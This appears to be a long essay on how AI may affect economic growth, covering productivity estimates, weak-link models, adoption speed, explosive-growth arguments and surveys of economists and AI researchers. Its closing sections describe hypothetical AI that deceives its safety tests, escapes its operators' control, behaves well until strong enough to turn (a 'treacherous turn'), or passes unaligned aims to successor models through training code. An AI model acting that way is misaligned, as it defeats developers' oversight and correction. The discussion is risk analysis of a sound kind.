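Other economists have since applied the same method to different numbers. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, also in 2024, and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts about 42% of jobs as exposed to AI but assumes that AI will spread no faster than comparable technologies did. It estimates that productivity will be 1.5% higher by 2035, only about twice Acemoglu's figure. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and Schief projected gains for 65 American industries and estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

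Anthropic has better data on what people use AI for. Its *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional working alone. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude put the time saved at about 80%. If the whole American economy adopted such AI over ten years, labour productivity (output per hour of work) would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%. TFP would then be more than 11% higher after a decade, compared with Acemoglu's 0.7%.

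Most of the difference comes from the size of the saving on each task. A worker who saves 80% of the time on a task does it five times as fast. Anthropic's totals imply that the tasks it counted take up about 11% of paid working time, which is more than Acemoglu's 4.6% but still a small part of the economy.

Claude was in effect rating its own usefulness. When checked against software projects with recorded working times, its estimates tracked the real times almost as well as the developers' own estimates did. But the conversations don't record how long people spent checking and correcting the answers. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down, though many of these trials used older models.

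In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted its estimate of the extra labour productivity growth from AI to account for tasks on which Claude fails, which lowered it from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. When it also assumed that workers can't easily make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, the estimate fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The main calculation left out tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times in a million conversations, but lowering that cutoff to 15 raised the estimate to about 5 percentage points.

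An extra percentage point a year would return American productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s. Most economists would consider that a great success, but it is tiny compared with the change Kurzweil predicts. However, Anthropic's figures are for a scenario in which AI stopped improving in 2025 and everyone spent the next ten years adopting it, so they cannot show whether much better AI would have only a modest effect.

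### The weakest link

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. If AI made half of all work free, the gain would depend on how essential the other half was to production.

Suppose output needs two equally important kinds of task, intellectual and physical, and that extra work of one kind is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with this property is the harmonic mean:

Y = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

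Y is output, a is the amount of intellectual work done, and b is the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI doubles the intellectual work, output rises to 1.33. A tenfold increase raises it to 1.82 and a hundredfold increase to 1.98. When a becomes infinite, 1/a falls to zero and output is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so infinite productivity in half of the economy's tasks only doubles output.

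Economists call a task that holds back the others a weak link. Michael Kremer modelled weak links in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Good engines could not make up for a failed seal. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises how Charles Jones applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet.

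Jones and Tonetti give a general formula. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between labour and computing power as it was earlier. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is 0.5. If s is also 0.5, the formula gives 2, as before. The table applies the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third.

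| σ | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | About 38 times today's GDP |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so in their model even perfect, free cognitive labour raises GDP by less than a fifth. This result depends heavily on σ, and nobody has measured how well an economy adjusts when such a large share of its work becomes free, because that has never happened.

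The formula also leaves displaced workers idle. In the harmonic mean example, if the people who used to do intellectual work move into physical work and are equally good at it, the amount of physical work doubles and output rises to four times its original level. Many lawyers would be poor electricians, but over twenty years the next generation could train for different jobs. Filippucci and colleagues found something similar for the Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving industries take up a growing share of spending and drag down average growth. The drag was small when workers and capital could move freely between industries.

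### Past automation and two futures

Jones and Tonetti split American growth since 1950 into its sources to see how weak links have affected it so far. They estimate that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks. In their account, automation matters because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023.

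This accounting depends on estimates Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

They then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research, and the resulting ideas lead to more automation. In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector. Growth speeds up, but only from 2% to about 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than with steady growth.

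In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes a version in which growth in this scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and argues that even this is too slow. It forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

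The two scenarios differ in how fast machines improve, and we can't tell from the historical record which pace AI will follow. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep a few. So 150 years of steady 2% growth is weaker evidence against an eventual explosion in growth than it seems.

### Slow adoption

Weak links would limit growth even if every firm adopted AI at once. A separate argument is that adoption will take time. Suppose AI can make an economy 20% more productive once everyone uses it well. If that takes ten years, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth over that period, compared with only 0.6 points if it takes thirty.

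Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades. They contrast this view with treating AI as something like a separate species. They stress in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

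They separate several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms start using the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. A better model immediately improves only the first step. The later steps take time because products need testing in real conditions, mistakes in medicine or finance can cause serious harm, and people have to learn new habits and rewrite contracts, job descriptions and laws.

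Electricity is the standard example. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, describes how factories became only a little more efficient when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned the factory floor. A steam engine drove every machine through long shafts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order the work required.

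There are reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. It runs on computers and phones that people already own, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires. AI can also help firms reorganise to use it, which an electric motor couldn't do, by writing the software that connects it to their records and training their staff. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Anthropic's programmers switched to AI for most of their code in about sixteen months. But programmers at an AI company are among the most willing and best-equipped users, and few laws restrict what they may delegate to AI. A hospital or court could not switch that quickly even if it wanted to.

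By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, with more emphasis on how powerful AI may become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They still expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change.

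The quadrant in the title belongs to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously, and want AI to fit existing professions and institutions. Kapoor and his colleagues want more people to take both seriously, and they treat bottlenecks as problems to work on. For example, if slow drug trials would delay AI's benefits, they ask how to make testing faster. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

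Their forecast therefore depends partly on policy. If governments and firms followed their advice and removed many of the bottlenecks, AI would change the economy faster than they now expect. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that even in AI research, regulation or slow adoption may keep a person in a job that AI could do as well and as cheaply.

### What firms and national statistics show

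Surveys of executives are consistent with slow adoption. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had affected neither their productivity nor their number of employees over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years, which is modest even compared with the newer Hulten estimates.

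Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found more positive results. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, and labour productivity had risen, most of all in finance and highly skilled services. But for 2026, the executives reported an average gain in labour productivity of 3.0%, while their revenue figures implied an average gain of 1.8% and a median of zero, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The survey appeared in March, so the 2026 figures must be largely expectations.

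The executives may be right about AI's productivity gains even if their firms' accounts show smaller ones. If a law firm writes contracts twice as fast and competition forces it to halve its prices, its revenue per lawyer stays the same, but its clients are better off. National statistics should pick up such gains if they track prices properly.

American productivity statistics have improved. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's 1.4% average. Officials had just cut their count of jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, so fewer workers than expected had produced the output. Brynjolfsson thinks firms spent several years investing in AI and reorganising around it, which holds productivity down at first,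 and are now starting to benefit.

One year of data can't establish that. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and Anthropic gives an average of 2.1% since 1947, so 2.7% would not be remarkable. The figure also covers every cause of productivity growth, and officials revise both job counts and output estimates as they get better data. The Economist doubted that AI was behind the improvement. It objected that estimates which multiply hours of AI use by the time saved assume that workers put all the saved time to good use, and ignore the low-quality output that other people have to fix.

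The measurements fit a modest forecast, but they would also fit the early years of explosive growth, since most of them describe firms that were using the AI of 2025 a few hours a week. GDP also doesn't capture everything that matters. Jones suggests that the largest benefits of AI may be in health, and most people would value several extra decades of healthy life far more than the growth in income over the same decades.

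### How growth could reach 30% a year

Standard growth models can also produce explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out the conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate without limit. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments that AI able to replace most human labour could raise growth roughly tenfold, to about 30% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles every 2.6 years.

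The argument starts from how the supply of workers limits growth now. A firm that buys a second excavator but has only one driver gains little. Across a typical economy, doubling all machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. Investment therefore has diminishing returns, and the number of workers grows slowly because people take twenty years to raise and usually have small families.

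If AI and robots can do nearly all jobs, a factory can build the driver as well as the excavator. Doubling the machines then doubles the workforce too, and output doubles. Returns no longer diminish, and the growth rate depends on how quickly machines pay for more machines:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

The table assumes that 5% of the machines wear out each year, as Jones and Tonetti do for capital in general. AI chips wear out or become obsolete faster than that.

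| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth if the economy invests 20% of output | Growth if it invests 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40, about today's ratio for all capital | 3% | 15% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 45% |
| $1.75 | 30% | 83% |

A fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year if machines earned back their cost no faster than they do now and their owners reinvested no more than people do now. To reach 30%, machines would have to earn back their cost quickly, or their owners would have to reinvest much more. Both seem possible if a robot that costs $50,000 can do $50,000 worth of work a year. A worker in a rich country often earns more than that, and a robot can also work at night.

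Better technology then speeds up the loop. A larger automated economy can run more AI researchers, who design cheaper and more productive machines, so each dollar of machines produces more. Jones's equation has the same feedback when AI is the researcher, but this loop also includes mines, power stations and factories. In the full model, growth keeps accelerating and reaches a singularity.

Real growth would stop well short of infinity. At 30% a year, output grows about a thousandfold in 26 years, and AI can't create more land or raw materials. Even a few doublings would need a great deal of energy and construction. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the speed of automation, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody could yet justify high confidence in it.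 That seems right, because the model only shows what would follow if automation were nearly complete.

### How completely AI can replace people

Economists who expect gradual change use much the same equations as forecasters who expect explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines take over every task, and Charles Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper that the explosive forecasts build on. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to weak links, the tasks that limit total output however well the others are done. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links, which delays the large gains.

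The crucial assumption is therefore how completely AI and robots can substitute for people. If 5% of tasks always need a person, making the other 95% infinitely productive multiplies output by only about 3.6 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5% a year. If machines can also do the last 5%, growth explodes in the same model.

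Human-level AI could take over cognitive labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, and still leave people to lay pipes, care for patients and repair roofs. The 30% forecasts will come true only if robots can also do this work reliably and cheaply, in buildings that were never designed for them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will likely keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

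In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) agrees that the debate depends on whether AI can do everything people do, and asks why anyone still expects that it won't. Companies can pay people to record themselves at any job and train the next model on the recordings, and investors are putting large sums into robotics. This method is plausible, but a recording of an electrician at work doesn't capture how the wire felt, and a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts may be no use in a house full of live cables. Sceptics now have to explain why AI won't be able to do all work on a screen, but they can still ask for evidence that robots can do physical work.

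Some jobs may also stay human because customers want a person. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport, where a robot that played better football would not replace the footballers. People might spend a growing share of their income on human services, which would slow measured GDP growth even while the supply of everything else grew very rapidly. Weak links of this kind would limit abundance much less than a shortage of electricians would, because a shortage of human footballers wouldn't stop machines from building houses.

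The speed of automation matters almost as much as its completeness. In the example where people keep 5% of tasks permanently, output still rises 3.6-fold. Spread over fifty years, that is growth of about 2.6% a year, which is not explosive. If AI and robots took over the other 95% of tasks in a single decade, growth would average almost 14% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained, before slowing again.

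## What economists and AI researchers expect

Nobody can observe an economy in which AI does 95% of the work, so any forecast of one rests partly on judgement. Several surveys have asked economists and AI researchers for their judgements. Respondents generally expect modest effects on economic growth, but this is less true of their other forecasts.

### The March 2026 forecasting study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest worked on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average to complete, and experts earned $100 an hour.

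Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today, but it did not have to be widely used.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
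| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Outdoes every human freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI's abilities, and the average AI expert gave 62%. Yet the median forecast for American economic growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group, slightly above the 2% typical of official forecasts and nearly the same as recent growth.

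Participants then forecast the economy assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

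In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the American economy to be about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise would. They expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% to 55%, with about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, due to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. These changes are large, but no group's median forecast is close to growth of 30% a year.

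The economists' main reason was slow adoption. Even if AI can outdo people at most tasks by 2030, they expect it to assist with only 24% of working hours that year and 62% in 2050. They also expect about a fifth of the labour force to remain in office and analytical jobs.

Faster adoption would greatly change the result. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year. They present this as a scenario, not a prediction, but it suggests that the survey's low figures depend on AI's abilities going largely unused for years.

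### What the forecasters disagree about

People may disagree about growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite, that it was about the economics. They also found that opinions differed much more within groups than between them.

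They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts. For growth in 2030, the split is

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
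| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects is roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. Both are much smaller than the uncertainty individual economists express.

The 0.3% is so low partly because these economists think rapid progress would not change growth very much. Suppose two of them agree that growth will be 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.4% otherwise, but one gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts would differ only slightly, at 2.5% and 2.6%. If both expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same probabilities would give forecasts of 4.3% and 7.9%. The result is therefore evidence about why economists who already expect a small effect disagree with each other, but much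 weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit on AI capability, so one participant might imagine AI that only just qualifies while another imagines superintelligence. The calculation would then count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because participants interpreted the scenarios in similar ways in their written explanations.

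In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They contrast this with Dario Amodei's suggestion of 10–15% and another Anthropic employee's advice to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay in Asterisk magazine, suggests that the two groups still disagree widely, even when they have an incentive to find common ground, because they start from different assumptions.

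### AI researchers on the intelligence explosion

The March 2026 study did not cover whether AI would improve itself. Surveys of AI researchers have covered this since Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median estimate was even odds of such machines by 2040. They then asked how soon afterwards machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

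*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports similar surveys from 2022 and 2023 and compares them with one from 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. These surveys had a more demanding starting point, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

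| Survey | Median chance of vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of the starting point | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 10% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. As they described it, AI does nearly all research and development, better AI speeds up further progress, and within five years this feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even", meaning 41–60%. For 2016, the only year for which the full distribution is available here, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

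Even odds of an explosion can be consistent with a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years, because the argument for an explosion allows up to five. Technology could also advance ten times faster before machines were vastly better at every profession. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an explosion overall but gave it substantial credence. Even that is striking, because a tenfold acceleration of all technology is far more than any group of economists assumed in its growth forecast.

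These answers are old by the field's standards. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its newest data are from October 2023.

### Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviews

More recently, in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited, and they report the researchers' reasons for their views. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants through papers on AI that improves AI or on the intelligence explosion, eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts, recommendations from earlier participants, and a training programme for AI safety researchers.

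Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They usually argued that it would speed up every other danger or that society could not adapt in time. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Some participants worried about an explosion without forecasting one. In 16 of the interviews, the participant doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limits on computing power or data. Since 20 participants were worried, at least 11 of the 25 must have had both worries and doubts.

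Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, whereas academics were more sceptical and more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another and could see progress that outsiders could not. Sceptics answered that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics face the opposite pressure. One participant said that a researcher who raises the subject at a university risks "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes. The company staff probably did know more about current systems, but believers are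 also more likely to join such companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Who answers

The results of all these surveys depend heavily on who agrees to take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 121 (about 2.5%) are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience made little difference. But this weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in AI, which may make economists more willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire.

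Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much such selection can matter. Replies came from 65% of the people who had attended Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise, and from 10% of the members of the Greek AI association. The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited AI researchers. The overall figure of 75% therefore depends on who replied.

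Grace and colleagues' sample is much larger and less vulnerable to this problem. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. But each participant saw only some of the questions. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows that 299 people answered the intelligence explosion question in 2023.

AI company staff gain when investors believe that AI will transform the economy, and economists who have published cautious forecasts have reputations to protect. These incentives don't make either group's forecasts wrong, but they are a reason not to treat either group as neutral.

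### How the question is put

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made respondents think harder about the obstacles. Nobody knows which date better represents what researchers believe.

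Smaller changes to the question also affect the forecasts. Participants who named the year by which the chance of such machines would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away.

A similar problem arose in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario was the closest match. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will say "rapid" and 77% will say "moderate" does not believe there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute corrected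 its report.

Karger and colleagues accept that their March 2026 study may have pulled the forecasts towards the historical average by prominently displaying past growth rates on its forecasting page.

### Forecasts after February 2026

The jump in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision came only after the main surveys ended. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that by September OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Neither the economists in the March study nor the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had seen these developments. Experts had also underestimated how soon some earlier gains would come. Soon after LEAP's December 2025 survey closed, a new model reached the score on a hard programming test that the median expert had forecast for 2030, according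 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

LEAP's experts have changed their views only slightly. In the spring of 2026, they rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

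Growth forecasts have remained low by Silicon Valley's standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a June and July 2026 survey in which the median LEAP expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. In the same scenario, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, up from 79 in 2023. That gain averages about 0.2 years of life expectancy per calendar year, whereas Kurzweil's longevity escape velocity requires at least one. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported another of the institute's surveys, in which roughly four in five participants in every group expected 2030 to closely resemble the present.

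### Where "modest" fails

All of these growth figures are fair evidence for a modest forecast. AI experts give higher figures than economists, but their median is also within the range that rich countries have experienced before.

Those figures don't support a claim about AI's effects as a whole. On LEAP's scale of importance, the average expert gave a 24% chance that AI in 2040 would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. A forecaster can consistently believe this and still expect GDP to grow slowly, because GDP measures only what people buy and sell and may respond late to a change in how they live.

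The claim also fails for AI researchers asked directly about an explosion. Their median answer was even odds, which is far from confidence either way. Nor do their views on policy suggest that they expect little to happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

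## Why some thinkers treat an intelligence explosion as a separate danger

An AI that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous whether it took two years to develop or thirty. People who single out an intelligence explosion also worry that AI would improve faster than anyone could respond. Someone can take this danger seriously without predicting an explosion. Ord lists several dangers of this kind, but he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion.

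### Less time to notice and correct mistakes

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries of the century after 1925 had come within ten years. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

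An intelligence explosion would speed up technology, but people would still read, argue and vote at their old speed. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just run faster. Instead, it would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be one reason it didn't meet to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the trial results.

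MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. Using a version of Jones's equation, they calculate that this would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade, and they cautiously project that AI would raise it ten-million-fold. But in a footnote they try a different formula, in which extra researchers help less and less because many experiments must be done in sequence. Under that formula, the ten-million-fold rise speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

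A faster pace is dangerous only if AI speeds up threats more than defences. In computer security, the two might advance together, since both are largely software. Defence is harder in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

### Bigger jumps and inherited flaws

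People usually learn how a technology goes wrong from versions too weak to do much damage. Ord argues that self-improvement could remove this chance by making each new model far more capable than the last. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace of progress, AI can deceive its safety tests a year before it can escape its operators' control. A company that releases a model every six months will release one or two that can deceive but not escape, and its researchers may catch them. If progress is ten times as fast, each release covers five years of ordinary progress, and the first model that can deceive the tests can probably escape as well.

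This argument assumes that weak systems fail in ways that teach people about strong ones. Bostrom questioned this in *Superintelligence* by describing a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people only once it is strong enough to win. If AI behaved like that, gradual progress would be less reassuring, and the difference between a fast and a slow rise would shrink.

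Flaws could also pass from one system to the next. An AI that writes training code or grades its successor's answers could reward the successor for sharing its aims, and the successor could do the same. Ord warns that one unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developers', might corrupt every later system this way. It would need to do enough of the development work that nobody noticed, and it would need a reliable way to give a successor particular aims, which human developers don't yet have. Accidental flaws could spread without such a method. If a model tends to overstate its results and its reports become training data, its successors may learn the same habit.

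Models can inherit flaws from earlier models at any pace of development, but a faster pace makes the problem worse because developers may build many more generations on a flawed model before anyone finds the flaw.

### A small lead could become overwhelming

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He expected the leading project to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and he compared that gap with the length of the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader may finish it before any other project starts, whereas over decades several projects would go through it at the same time.

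MacAskill and Moorhouse give a mathematical version. Suppose two rivals grow along the same curve, one of them a year ahead. If growth is exponential and doubles output every year, the leader is always exactly twice as large. If output instead grows as e^(t²), with t in years, the ratio between them is

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

This is about 20 after one year and 150 after two. A one-year lead can therefore become overwhelming even though the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

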